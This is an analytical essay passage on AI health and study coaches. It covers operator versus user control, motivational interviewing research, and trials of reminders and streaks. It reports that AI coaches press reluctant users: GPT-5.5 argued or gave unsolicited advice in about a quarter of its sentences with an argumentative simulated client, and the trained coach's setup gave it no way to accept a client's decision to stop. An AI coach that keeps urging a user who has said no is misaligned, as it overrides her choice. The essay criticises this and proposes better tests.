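- Claude doesn't deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or manipulate them through false urgency, threats or their emotions. It can't invent a deadline after which her knee will never recover.
- Claude doesn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. An operator can call the coach Emma, but a patient who feels she would be letting Emma down is entitled to find out that Emma is software.
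- Claude refuses to take part in clearly illegal conduct against users, which includes breaches of privacy and consumer law.
- Claude keeps up basic courtesy and ignores instructions to demean users. It won't call her lazy.

Within these limits, the operator can still give the coach no way to cancel for the user, keep the conversation on rehabilitation and have the coach argue honestly for carrying on. Nothing on the list entitles a user to make the coach stop arguing. A coach could respect every item and still bring up the exercises each afternoon for a month. At some point that would conflict with the broader principle that operators can't use Claude against the people it is talking to, but Claude would have to judge when, probably without knowing how many times the user has already said no. An operator could settle this with one line in its instructions, such as "if the user repeats that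 she wants to stop, stop urging her and tell her how to leave".

Anthropic's test is whether a person's reliance is of a kind they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn programming, and can reasonably leave the work to Claude. But if she has said she wants to learn, giving her finished code may defeat her purpose. For coaches, the test can support reliance or count against it. A pupil who wants to pass algebra might not, on reflection, endorse depending on a tutor for every answer. A patient might gladly depend on daily prompts for three months after surgery but be dismayed to still need them after three years.

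Anthropic uses the test of what a person would endorse on reflection to decide what sort of dependence Claude should encourage, alongside an instruction to respect people's decisions. A coach should not ignore what the patient is telling it now because it reasons that she would endorse its persistence on reflection. The two companies have similar positions on this point. The coach may consider what she would want on reflection when it chooses what to tell her, but whether to quit remains her choice.

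### Study mode and its locks

An operator can let users turn a mode off and also let someone else remove that option, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's study mode. In this mode, the model asks questions, explains ideas in steps and checks understanding, where it might otherwise just give the answer. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* describes the controls. Users normally turn the mode on from a menu and turn it off by deleting the word "Study" from the message box. Parents with a linked teenage account can set "Study hours", and administrators of some school and university workspaces can require the mode.

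| Control | Who holds it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary study mode | The user | A conversation in which the user selects it | The user can remove it |
| Study hours | A linked parent or guardian | Eligible new conversations during the chosen times | Existing conversations, GPTs, Projects and all other times |
| School requirement | The administrator of an eligible ChatGPT Edu workspace | Regular conversations in that workspace | GPTs and Projects |
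| Quiet hours | A linked parent or guardian | All use of ChatGPT on the linked account during the chosen times | All other times |

(GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT, and Projects are folders that keep related chats and files together.)

The school's lock on study mode is stricter than study hours, because it has no timetable and removes the option to switch the mode off from the screen. During study hours, a teenager can avoid the mode by continuing a conversation she started earlier or by opening a Project. OpenAI tells users with a managed setting to ask their parent or administrator to change it, but doesn't say outright whether a teenager can delete the word "Study" once a conversation has started in that mode. Even with the mode on, the model sometimes gives a direct answer.

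Both locks apply only within the account. People can use ChatGPT without signing in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, and a pupil can always open another company's chatbot, so these controls only inconvenience a determined 15-year-old. They may still help a pupil who half wants to study and would otherwise take the easy route from habit.

More importantly, none of the controls keeps a pupil in a session. Both study locks restrict only how ChatGPT helps her. During Study hours, she can't easily get the kind of help she would prefer, but she can close the window without finishing the problem. Only Quiet hours restrict whether she can use ChatGPT, and they do so by blocking access.

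The locks are also controlled outside the conversation. A parent can't change the schedule by asking the model, so a teenager can't change it by pretending to be her mother. The model therefore doesn't have to judge who is typing or how good her excuse is. The same arrangement would suit a rehabilitation app, where a patient could pause or end the programme from a settings page without convincing the coach.

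### Should the operator have the last word?

The best argument for operator authority is that some services don't work without it. Withholding answers can help pupils learn, but a tutor can't do that if it gives the answer whenever a pupil asks. A teacher who tells the tutor to withhold answers already expects pupils to ask for them. If the model let every such request override her instruction, no school could offer this kind of tutor, even to pupils who want one.

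This argument is convincing, but only about the teaching method. A human tutor who won't do a pupil's homework still lets him go home. ChatGPT's ordinary study mode also shows that a tutor can be both firm and easy to leave. A pupil who pleads is supposed to get another hint, but he can return to the usual ChatGPT by deleting one word. An operator that wants the power to keep a user in the programme needs a further argument.

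OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives developers broad latitude on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. This is reasonable for a runner who has a dozen coaching apps to choose from. If her coach nags, she can switch to another app, and the company loses a customer.

A hospital chose the knee patient's app, and a school chose the girl's algebra tutor. Suppliers still compete, but they compete to please the buyer. A hospital comparing two apps may well prefer the one with the higher completion rate, even if that app achieved it by wearing patients down. Users also can't easily compare apps by rules they can't see. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not be aware of a developer's instructions. It commits to making the important rules behind its own consumer products visible, but only encourages outside developers to do the same.

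Defenders of operators can answer that authority can be legitimate even when the people under it didn't choose it. Pupils don't choose their maths teachers, and few people think a 13-year-old should be able to refuse to learn algebra. A hospital can't run a different app for every patient. Its physiotherapists know far more about stiff knees than a patient does, and a coach that quietly dropped their programme because a patient argued persuasively would be dangerous.

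For the pupil, that answer mostly works. Her school has real authority over her schoolwork, but she needs a person to appeal to because the tutor may be wrong about her. She may have already mastered the skill, or be stuck because she missed three weeks through illness, and a teacher who hears about it can change the assignment. If the tutor has no way to refer her to a teacher, it holds her to the school's assignment without anyone at the school judging whether she should continue.

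An adult patient has reason to listen to the hospital's expertise, and the coach should leave her prescription unaltered until a physiotherapist has reviewed it. But that expertise doesn't entitle the hospital to stop her from quitting at home, since she would be free to walk out of a session in the clinic. The hospital can reasonably instruct the coach to explain the risks of stopping, ask about warning signs and tell the physiotherapist that she has stopped. Because a patient who believes she will lose her follow-up appointment has no real choice about the app, the hospital should also make sure she can continue her treatment without it, for example by providing the exercises on paper and still answering her calls.

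## How counsellors answer a client who wants to stop, and how well AI copies them

A coach's explanation of the risks of stopping can sound like concern or like a telling-off. Counsellors who treat heavy drinkers have dealt with this problem for decades, because many of their clients don't want to give up drinking and will defend it if lectured. Their best-known solution is motivational interviewing, which the psychologist William Miller first described in 1983. *Supporting and Non-Stigmatizing Communication in the Process of Weight Change* lists smoking, weight loss, physical activity and asthma among the things clinicians have since used it for.

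Motivational interviewing helps a little. Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language*, cite a meta-analysis of 119 studies in which it beat alternative treatments by 0.22 standard deviations. This means the average client who receives it does better than about 59% of people who receive something else.

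### The four processes

*Motivational Interviewing for Workers with Disabling Musculoskeletal Disorders* describes the four processes of motivational interviewing: engaging, focusing, evoking and planning. Suppose a counsellor is seeing Martin, a 58-year-old warehouse worker with high blood pressure.

The counsellor starts by engaging, which means building a working relationship with her client, Martin. She asks how he is and listens to the answer before she asks about his health. They then move on to focusing, where they agree on what to talk about. His doctor may have sent him about his weight, while Martin is more bothered by getting out of breath on the stairs.

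The evoking step distinguishes the method from ordinary politeness. The counsellor gets Martin to say why he would like to be fitter, on the theory that people are more easily persuaded by arguments they make themselves. In the final step, planning, Martin settles on a small, definite action, such as a 30-minute walk on weekday evenings.

The processes overlap, and a counsellor often has to go back. If Martin says "I'm done" while they are discussing which evenings to walk, he may never have cared much about the goal, and she needs to return to focusing. Some counsellors never reach a plan. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (Dobber, Latour and colleagues, 2020) examined 66 recorded sessions in which five therapists talked to 14 Dutch patients about taking antipsychotic medicine. None of the sessions contained a change plan.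 An AI coach that works through the processes in a fixed order will tend to push on to the plan regardless.

During evoking, the counsellor listens for two kinds of statement. Change talk is anything the client says in favour of changing, such as "I'd like to keep up with my grandson." Sustain talk is anything he says in favour of staying as he is, such as "I'm too tired after work." Most people who are unsure about changing say both kinds of thing. Researchers also grade how strong a statement is. On the −5 to +5 scale used by Llanes and colleagues, "I will probably quit" scores +2, while saying there is no doubt about it scores +5.

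"Stop messaging me" isn't sustain talk but an instruction, and even very skilful listening is no substitute for following it.

### Replying to "I'm packing it in"

When a client argues for giving up, most people want to correct them immediately by warning them, offering a solution or cheering them up. Counsellors call this the righting reflex, and they spend much of their training learning to resist it.

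The counsellor first reflects what the client said. A simple reflection repeats the content, and a complex one adds the meaning or feeling behind it. A double-sided reflection includes the client's reasons both for stopping and for carrying on. She then says plainly that the choice is his. This is true, and he has less reason to resist when he doesn't have to defend his freedom to choose.

If the counsellor has advice, she asks whether the client wants it. She also asks one open question, which he can't answer with yes or no. The coaching instructions in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* allow no more than one question per reply, because several in a row feel like an interrogation. If the client still says no, the counsellor accepts it.

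Here are two ways of answering Martin three weeks into his walking plan. His lines are the same in both to make the replies easier to compare.

| Martin | Motivational reply | Confrontational reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm packing in the walking. By the time I get home I'm shattered." | "You've got nothing left by seven, and the walk feels like another shift." | "Everyone's tired after work. You have to push through it." |
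| "I did like it at first. Now I just feel guilty every night I skip it." | "You enjoyed it, and it's turned into something to feel bad about. It's up to you whether you carry on." | "You should feel a bit guilty, with your blood pressure." |
| "I can't see when I'd fit it in." | "Can I tell you what some people on long shifts do?" He nods. "They walk for ten minutes at lunch. What do you make of that?" | "Walk for ten minutes at lunch. Anyone can find ten minutes." |
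| "Maybe. But no, I want to leave it for now." | "All right, we'll leave it there. If you ever want to start again, give me a ring." | "You'll regret it. I'm putting you down for Monday." |

Both counsellors give the same advice about lunch. The first one asks before giving it, and then asks what Martin thinks of it. She also notices that "I did like it at first" is change talk and repeats it back to him, without ignoring the rest of what he said.

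The counsellor's last reply is the hardest to get right. She can do everything else well and still spoil the conversation by asking one more clever question after Martin has said no. Her acceptance also has to change what happens afterwards. If she has told him "we'll leave it there", he shouldn't get a reminder the next evening to go for a walk.

### Whether the wording matters

To test this, researchers record sessions and have trained coders label what each person says. They then check whether the counsellor's technique correlates with what clients say, and whether what clients say correlates with what they do later.

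*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 such studies with 3,025 participants. Most were about alcohol or other drugs, and the sessions lasted 42 minutes on average. The original researchers supplied data for 34 of the 36 studies, including unpublished results, so bias towards publishing positive findings is less of a concern.

Magill and colleagues counted open questions, reflections and affirmations (remarks on a client's strengths) as consistent with the method, and confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice as inconsistent. In the table, "risk behaviour" means whatever the client was meant to cut down, usually drinking.

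| What the researchers compared | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| Amount of consistent technique and amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| Amount of consistent technique and amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Amount of inconsistent technique and amount of change talk | not significant |
| Amount of inconsistent technique and amount of sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Consistent share of technique and change talk's share of client talk for or against change | 0.11 |
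| Amount of change talk and later risk behaviour | about 0 |
| Amount of sustain talk and later risk behaviour | 0.19 |
| Change talk's share and later risk behaviour | −0.16 |

Clients who argued more for staying as they were ("sustain talk") did worse afterwards, but those who argued more for changing ("change talk") did no better. Change talk predicted behaviour only when researchers measured it as a share of both kinds of talk combined. Perhaps clients argue for change partly out of politeness, because they know the counsellor hopes to hear it. An AI coach should therefore be slow to treat "I know I should keep going" as a sign that the user wants to.

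Sustain talk isn't a strong predictor either. If half of all clients did badly and half used a lot of sustain talk, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 60% of those who used a lot of it did badly, compared with about 40% of the others. That is useful for adjusting a guess about whether a user's wish to stop is settled, but far too weak to decide the matter.

In *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern among 50 men in Goa, India, receiving counselling for harmful drinking. Raters judged the counsellor's skill in the first session and the client's talk in the second, and other staff measured drinking three months after the men enrolled. Less talk against change predicted less drinking, but talk in favour of change did not predict drinking. The sample was small, and the researchers accepted weaker evidence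 than usual by setting the significance threshold at 0.10 instead of 0.05.

The 0.40 is awkward because, in theory, good technique should reduce sustain talk. Counsellors who used more good technique heard more sustain talk as well as more change talk. Session length explains some of this, since a long session contains more of everything, but Magill and colleagues don't think it explains all of it. A counsellor who makes it safe to discuss both sides will hear both. Magill and colleagues advise against avoiding sustain talk, because that would bring back the lecturing that the method was meant to replace. They also cite studies that followed conversations remark by remark, in which good technique was more likely to lead to change talk than to sustain talk.

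This isn't true of every group of clients. Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, coded sessions with 62 adults who were taking HIV medicine. Clients had a smaller share of change talk when counsellors used more good technique. The researchers suggest that influence may run both ways, so a reluctant client may lead a counsellor to use more skill. Nothing the counsellor or patient said predicted whether the patient took their pills on time the following week, as recorded by electronic bottle caps. Taking medicine on time depends on more than motivation, and so does finding half an hour in a long day, as Martin has to.

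### What the correlations leave open

None of these correlations shows that sustain talk causes people to fail. A man who is set on drinking will probably tell his counsellor so and then go on drinking, and stopping him from saying it would change nothing. Confrontation may be linked to sustain talk because it makes clients resist, or because counsellors confront clients who are already resisting. The Goa study measured the talk before the outcome, which makes it less likely that the outcome influenced the talk, but the clients who said less against change may still have differed in other ways from the start.

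The effects are also too small to support the whole theory. If technique affected behaviour only by changing the balance of what clients say, its effect would be roughly the product of the two relevant correlations, 0.11 and 0.16, which is about 0.02, or almost nothing. Magill and colleagues acknowledge that more must be happening in these sessions than the theory describes.

Empathy didn't predict outcomes in the meta-analysis, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The counsellors were carefully trained and supervised for trials, so nearly all of them scored well on empathy and they rarely confronted clients. This makes it hard to tell from the recordings how low empathy or confrontation affects clients.

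*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues, 2014), a review of counselling for heavy drinkers, describes a trial that recruited 18 counsellors, from beginners to experts. Young men who had a highly skilled session did better than men who had no session, while those who had a less skilled session did not differ significantly from those who had no session. This is closer to a test of skill, although it doesn't directly show that the skilled sessions worked better than the less skilled ones.

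In another analysis from the same review, set in a hospital emergency department, less skilled counsellors helped mainly the patients who already seemed able to change, while skilled ones helped the rest too. Avoiding bad moves mattered more than making many good ones. If that holds for AI, a coach that never argues with a user may do more good than one that offers excellent reflections but occasionally gives a warning.

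Dobber and colleagues found that after a reflection or question about taking the medicine, the patient's next remark was change talk about 70% of the time, compared with about 6% after affirmations and reminders that the patient was in control. Training an AI coach to produce as much change talk as possible might therefore teach it to stop telling users that the choice is theirs. A coach should say so because it's true, and users need to know it whether or not it motivates them.

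### Steering a person who is free to choose

A motivational counsellor tells clients that the choice is theirs while trying to influence what they choose. Dobber and colleagues included both aims in their worksheet for analysing sessions: the therapist should emphasise the patient's control over his decisions and keep the conversation moving towards the change goal. They acknowledge that the therapist deliberately influences the patient's motivation.

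One published reply is that the method works with the client's own reasons. *Supporting and Non-Stigmatizing Communication in the Process of Weight Change* describes the aim as change that begins with the patient and isn't imposed from outside. This does differ from lecturing, because the counsellor can't draw out a reason that Martin doesn't have. But she chooses which of his reasons to dwell on. If he gives three for walking and three against, and she asks him to expand only on the first three, he will leave with a lopsided picture of his own views. He may not notice this, though he would notice a lecture.

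Another reply is that the counsellor is steering the client towards a goal he agreed to during focusing, but often he made no such agreement. Three-quarters of the samples in Magill and colleagues' meta-analysis were people who weren't seeking treatment, and its criteria allowed studies of students whose college had sent them for counselling after they broke its alcohol rules. A client who did agree can also change his mind. When Martin says he is dropping the walking, he is withdrawing the permission that made the steering acceptable, and the counsellor has to ask whether he would like to talk about it at all.

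Miller and his colleague Rose have also addressed when a counsellor should stay neutral. They discuss the decisional balance, an exercise in which the client goes through the pros and cons of changing. According to Gaume and colleagues, Miller and Rose advise against it when the client is ambivalent and treatment is meant to encourage change. The counsellor should then draw out only the reasons for changing. By the same reasoning, the exercise suits decisions where the counsellor shouldn't favour any outcome, such as whether to donate a kidney.

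The evidence on weighing pros and cons with a client is mixed, and most of it comes from American college drinkers. In one trial that Gaume and colleagues describe, students who had a standard motivational session were drinking less after a month than students who had none. A second group, whose session also covered the pros and cons, showed no such advantage at that point. An early meta-analysis found slightly fewer alcohol problems when counsellors used the exercise, but a later one found smaller reductions in drinking. On balance, Gaume and colleagues think it may do some harm. If so, reviewing both sides with someone who is wavering can discourage him from changing, because it gives him another chance to repeat his reasons not to.

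An AI coach should choose its questions according to the user's goal. Two weeks after her operation, the knee patient has a sound goal of her own, and asking what she hoped to do with the new knee reminds her of it. Asking her to list the advantages of giving up could talk her out of it. The coach can ask a man who jogs for fun about the pros and cons of quitting even-handedly, since his answer has few consequences. In both cases, the coach should say which outcome it favours. Saying "I'm set up to help you keep exercising, so bear that in mind" takes a few seconds and lets the user allow for that bias in what follows.

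Neither approach is appropriate once the person has decided. In one of Dobber and colleagues' cases, a therapist supported a patient's autonomy and the patient became more motivated *not* to change. That counts as a failure in a trial about taking medicine, but telling people they are free to choose means little if they can't refuse.

### Interviews by instant messenger

Many AI coaches communicate by text, so it matters whether this kind of interview works by text. Llanes and colleagues tested that with 150 students who had mixed feelings about using cannabis or about not using it. They randomly assigned each student to talk to an interviewer in person or to exchange instant messages with one in the next room. The interviews took place in 2015 and involved no AI. Doctoral assistants conducted them from a four-page script.

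The conversations were also deliberately neutral. American states were legalising cannabis at the time, so the researchers left out the part of the method that steers people towards change and asked as many questions about the drug's benefits as about its drawbacks. They therefore call the conversations "motivational-type" interviews.

Typed interviews took three times as long as spoken ones (an average of 37.5 minutes, compared with 12.6) and produced half as many words (about 1,000, compared with 2,000). After the researchers adjusted for length, the shares of change talk and sustain talk didn't differ significantly between the two formats, though the difference in sustain talk was borderline (p = 0.05). So people type the same sorts of things that they say, but less of them, which gives a text-based coach less evidence for telling a bad day from a settled decision.

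Two months later, 112 of the students reported how often they had used cannabis. The averages were 12.4 times after spoken interviews and 10.0 after typed ones, which did not differ significantly. Strong commitment to cutting down seemed to predict less use after spoken interviews but not after typed ones. This relationship differed significantly between the two formats but was not significant in either format alone, so a larger study would have to confirm the finding. If it holds up, a typed "I'll definitely do it tomorrow" is a less reliable sign of what someone will do than a spoken one.

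The trial didn't score anyone on whether they accepted a decision to stop. The interviewers had no goal for the students, so the students had nothing to refuse.

### Google's health coach

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* describes a Google research system with three AI agents. One analyses data from devices such as fitness trackers, one supplies medical knowledge, and one coaches users with strategies that include motivational interviewing. The agents run on Gemini 2.0, a model family that Google has since replaced. The researchers ran ten evaluations, which involved more than 7,000 human ratings and about 1,100 hours of people's time.

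Two of the ten evaluations tested the coach alone. In one, 31 ordinary users each talked with two versions of the coach and rated both. In the other, professional health coaches gave 186 ratings of such conversations, with three coaches rating each conversation. Two more evaluations tested all three agents working together for 50 invented users, and collected 3,000 ratings from ordinary people and 750 from coaching experts.

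None of the ten evaluations is specifically about a user who wants to stop. The two evaluations of the whole system covered conversations about *achieving* personal health goals. That focus may come from how the researchers worked out what users need. They analysed 1,370 questions people had put to Google Search, Gemini, a Fitbit forum and a prototype, and a survey of 555 people who had tried the prototype. The needs they identified include help with adjusting a goal. But someone who has given up on a fitness plan is unlikely to ask about it online, so this method will tend to miss people who want to quit.

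### A coach that practised on a difficult client

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* deals with resistance more directly. It trained two language models together, one as the coach and one as the client. At certain points, the coach model wrote three possible replies, and the client model wrote three responses to each. A third model scored every coaching reply from 1 to 5 on drawing out change talk, handling sustain talk and showing empathy. Replies also got partial credit for how well the coach did later in the conversation.

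The coach then learned to prefer replies that were better on at least one of these scores and no worse on the others. The client learned to prefer replies that made the coach do badly. Over the first eight of 13 rounds, the share of the client's turns that the judge classed as mainly emotional rose from 13.5% to 82.5%. This tactic worked because a coach loses marks if it asks an upset person about their reasons for change before acknowledging how they feel.

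The researchers compared the finished coach with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, using four simulated clients. They also counted sentences that contained a counselling error, such as arguing, giving unsolicited advice or planning too early.

| Coach | Average score (1–5) | Sentences with an error | Errors with the most argumentative client |
|---|---|---|---|
| After practising against the client | 4.24 | 0.33% | 0.66% |
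| GPT-5.5 with the scoring rules in its instructions | 3.99 | 12.54% | 25.51% |
| GPT-5.5 with the same instructions as the trained coach | 3.73 | 11.62% | 28.27% |
| The trained coach before it practised | 2.77 | 25.45% | 36.24% |

With the argumentative client, GPT-5.5 scored almost as well as the trained coach when it was given the rules (3.79, compared with 3.88), but about a quarter of its sentences contained an error. A model can therefore score well on average and still argue often with the client. Operators often build a coach by writing instructions for a general model, and these results suggest that good instructions don't reliably keep it from pressing a reluctant user.

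No human clients took part in the test, and the scores came from the same kind of judge that had trained the coach. A human expert compared 80 pairs of replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on 62, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. The researchers had picked pairs with especially large differences in score, so agreement would probably be lower on pairs with closer scores.

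There was no separate score for accepting a client's decision to stop. The closest measure is the scale for handling sustain talk, where the description of a 5 includes making space for the client to say "no" to change without judgement. A coach can get credit for that without knowing how to respond once the client says no.

The rest of the set-up makes such a moment unlikely. The judge sorts clients into five states: engaged, ambivalent, resistant, emotional, or giving information. A client who has calmly decided to stop doesn't fit any of them, and the judge would probably class her as resistant, which implies she still has something to work through. In one example from the scoring rules, a client says he doesn't think coaching will help him. The model answer, which gets full marks for drawing out change talk, is to acknowledge his experience and then ask what would feel different this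 time. That is a good reply if he only has doubts, but not if he wants to leave.

The simulated client couldn't leave either. A practice session ended when the coach closed it or after eight coaching turns, and the coach had instructions to finish by arranging a follow-up for a specific day the next week. Also, if a reply that accepts a "no" gracefully draws out less change talk than one that asks another question, it is worse on one score, and the training rule then prevents the coach from ever learning to prefer it.

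A better test would include simulated clients who have firmly decided to stop, who politely decline to continue, decline again, and can end the conversation. Evaluators could count how many more times the coach urges them to continue and check whether it does what they asked. The test would also need clients who want to stop only because of a passing mood and would welcome one good question. Without them, a coach could get full marks by letting every client quit. Evaluators would have to decide in advance which clients are which and hide this from the coach, since a human counsellor meeting Martin doesn't know either.

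## Reminders, streaks and pressure: how much prompting helps

A counsellor has to wait for a client to turn up, but a coaching app can start the conversation itself, several times a day. According to *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space for Guidance in Digital Physical Activity Support*, nearly half of the people who firmly intend to be physically active don't follow through, often because of something temporary, such as how they feel that evening. A reminder at the right moment may help them, but it may also reach someone who has already thought about exercising and decided against it.

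The simplest way for an app to push users is a scheduled prompt, such as "Time for your knee bends" at four o'clock. Many apps also count streaks, the number of days in a row a user has done something. Some rank users on leaderboards, and some display disappointment, like the offended characters Alberts describes. Scheduled prompts mainly help people who would otherwise forget. Streaks, rankings and displays of disappointment also work on people who remember, by making it more unpleasant to skip a day.

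### HeartSteps and the half-hour after a prompt

It is hard to tell from ordinary use whether prompts work, because keen users tend to leave them on and reluctant users tend to switch them off. A standard randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing who gets the app, but it tests everything in the app at once. A micro-randomised trial tests individual prompts by randomising whether the app sends one each time it could, so the same person gets a prompt on some occasions and not on others.

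The best-known example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking and works with a wristband. Researchers tried it with 44 adults for six weeks. Five times a day, the software randomly chose whether to suggest a walk, suggest a break from sitting or send nothing. Any suggestion was suited to the person's situation, and the wristband counted steps for the next 30 minutes. The five times fell around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner, and participants picked the exact times. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), a guide to designing such trials, earlier data on people with jobs showed that their step counts varied most at these points in the day, so a prompt had the most room to make a difference.

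Five chances a day for 42 days give up to 210 comparisons per person. That makes up to 9,240 comparisons across 44 people, which is why so few participants can be enough. Rain, weekends and bad moods are equally likely on either side of the comparison.

| Suggestion | Extra steps in the next 30 minutes, averaged over the trial | Extra steps at the start of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Take a walk | 59 (24% more) | 271 (107% more) |
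| Either kind | 35 (14% more, p = 0.06) | 167 (66% more) |
| Break up sitting | no detectable effect | not given |

The average gain of 59 steps is roughly half a minute of walking, at about 100 steps a minute. People probably ignored most of the suggestions and took a proper walk after some of them. Even at the start, when a walking suggestion doubled the step count, the average gain was less than three minutes of walking, and it shrank over the following weeks. In another micro-randomised trial, which sent daily motivational texts to 93 students, the effect on their steps also faded.

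The half-hour measure doesn't show whether a prompt increases walking over the whole day. A man who walks at three because his phone suggested it may skip the walk he would have taken at five, leaving his daily total unchanged.

### Drink Less and the month after

A prompt can also increase use of an app for an hour and still drive people away over a month. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) measured engagement over both periods in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, a study of Drink Less, a free British app for people who drink heavily and want to cut down. The app normally sends one reminder a day to fill in a diary of drinks and moods.

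Every evening at eight for 30 days, the app randomly assigned each of 349 new users to get the standard reminder, a newly written message, or nothing. On average, users got the standard reminder on 30% of evenings, a new message on 30%, and nothing on 40%. The new messages gave a reason to use part of the app, for example that setting a doable goal can help you drink less.

| Opened the app | After the standard reminder | After a new message | After no message |
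|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | 13.1% | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Within 24 hours | 34.2% | 35.1% | 28.0% |

After adjusting for differences such as age and recent use, Bell and colleagues found that a reminder made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app within the hour. Even so, it took about 11 reminders to get one extra opening in that hour. Over 24 hours it took about 15, because some of the people who responded would have opened the app later anyway. Giving a reason in the reminder made no clear difference.

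To see whether reminders kept people using the app, the researchers sent 120 other users the standard reminder every day at 11 a.m. and sent 97 users none. They counted someone as having stopped on the first of seven days in a row without opening the app.

| Reminders | Median time before stopping | Stopped by day 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day at 11 a.m. | 11 days | 69% |
| Random, at 8 p.m. | 11 days | 66% |
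| None | 7 days | 73% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The trial was also much too small to settle the question, since Bell and colleagues had hoped for 2,000 users and recruited fewer than 600. A daily reminder may keep people for a few extra days, or it may do nothing. Reminders didn't appear to drive users away, but the messages were mild and came at most once a day.

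The trial also doesn't show whether anyone drank less, because people often filled in several days of the diary at once and the researchers judged the entries too unreliable to use. An operator that judges its prompts by how often users open the app could therefore be improving a number that has little to do with drinking.

Unlike in HeartSteps, the effect of the reminders didn't clearly fade. The best estimate is that a reminder multiplied the chance of opening the app by 3.8 on the first day and by about 3.1 on the thirtieth. But the data are also consistent with the effect halving or growing by 40% over that period, so the two trials don't necessarily conflict. If the results do differ, it may be partly because tapping a notification takes less effort than getting up and walking.

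### Habituation, burden and reactance

In connection with HeartSteps, *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), a companion guide to analysing these trials, raises two reasons prompts can stop working. One is habituation, which means that people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. The other is burden, which means that they still notice the prompt, but dealing with it has become a chore.

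A third possibility is reactance, the urge to resist or do the opposite when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened. Suppose Martin, the warehouse worker who was losing interest in his evening walks, is about to put his shoes on when a third message tells him he mustn't miss tonight. Going out would now feel like obeying his phone, so he stays in. He may also start to argue against walking in general, which he didn't object to ten minutes earlier.

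The right fix depends on why the prompts stopped working. If Martin has stopped noticing them, a few days without any may make the next one effective again. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) presents a method for timing prompts that accounts for how their effect wears off and recovers. If the prompts have become a chore, the app should send fewer or make them quicker to deal with. If the problem is reactance, meaning that he resists being told what to do, a break won't help much if the next message is another order.

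A micro-randomised trial could help to distinguish habituation from reactance. Habituation can reduce a prompt's effect to zero, but reactance can make it negative, so that people walk less after a prompt than they would without one. An average across users would hide this if most walked slightly more after a prompt and a few walked less.

A trial of whether prompting helps has to include sending no message as one of the options. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study in which each participant's motivational message comes from one of five systems, chosen at random each day. Some of the systems use a language model. Because every participant gets a message every day, the study can show which way of writing messages works best, but not whether a participant would have been better off without one.

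### Coaching without pressure

Health programmes based on self-determination theory, which rely on autonomy support, suggest that operators don't have to choose between pressing users and letting them drift. *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 experiments with 30,088 participants, covering behaviour such as exercise, diet and smoking.

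When the programmes ended, participants' health behaviour was 0.45 standard deviations better than that of the comparison groups, which put the average participant ahead of about 67% of the comparison group. At the last follow-up, between a week and 30 months later, the gap was 0.28, which put the average participant ahead of about 61%. These figures may be somewhat high, because 15 of the 73 studies didn't properly randomise people, and such studies reported larger effects on behaviour. A separate meta-analysis that included only randomised trials found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations.

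The programmes used about seven more supportive techniques than their comparison groups did, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. Only one technique, expressing confidence that the person could succeed, stood out for behaviour at follow-up. Using non-controlling language and giving a meaningful reason were associated with better psychological health. Ntoumanis and colleagues tested dozens of such links, so some will be flukes. Programmes that expressed confidence in people also raised their *controlled* motivation. Telling a patient "I know you can do this" may encourage her but also make her worry about letting somebody down.

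The meta-analysis shows that programmes can change behaviour without pressure. Its comparison groups generally got less support, and it doesn't compare support with guilt or nagging, so it doesn't show how much harm pressure does.

### What a broken streak does

The evidence on streaks is more direct. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies of what happens when an app shows people that they have kept or broken a streak. The experiments involved more than 4,000 people, and *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes them in more detail.

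In one experiment, everyone did four strength exercises in a row. The app logged all four for some participants but told others that it hadn't logged the last one. When asked what they wanted to do next, 66.2% of those with an unbroken log chose another strength exercise, compared with 57.9% of those with a gap. Both groups had done the same work and knew it, so only the record can explain the difference. The other participants chose a different type of exercise, though, so this experiment measured a preference for variety rather than a decision to quit.

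Another experiment, on language learning, also included people who saw no record. Compared with them, people who saw an unbroken streak were more likely to continue, and people who saw a broken one were less likely to. So a streak helps until the user misses a day, and then it gives her an extra reason to stop. A broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for the break and less when they could repair it.

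Silverman and Barasch think this happens because keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself. Almost half of participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak. That willingness is valuable to a company but not obviously to the user, and it is dangerous for the injured runner or the woman with an eating disorder discussed earlier.

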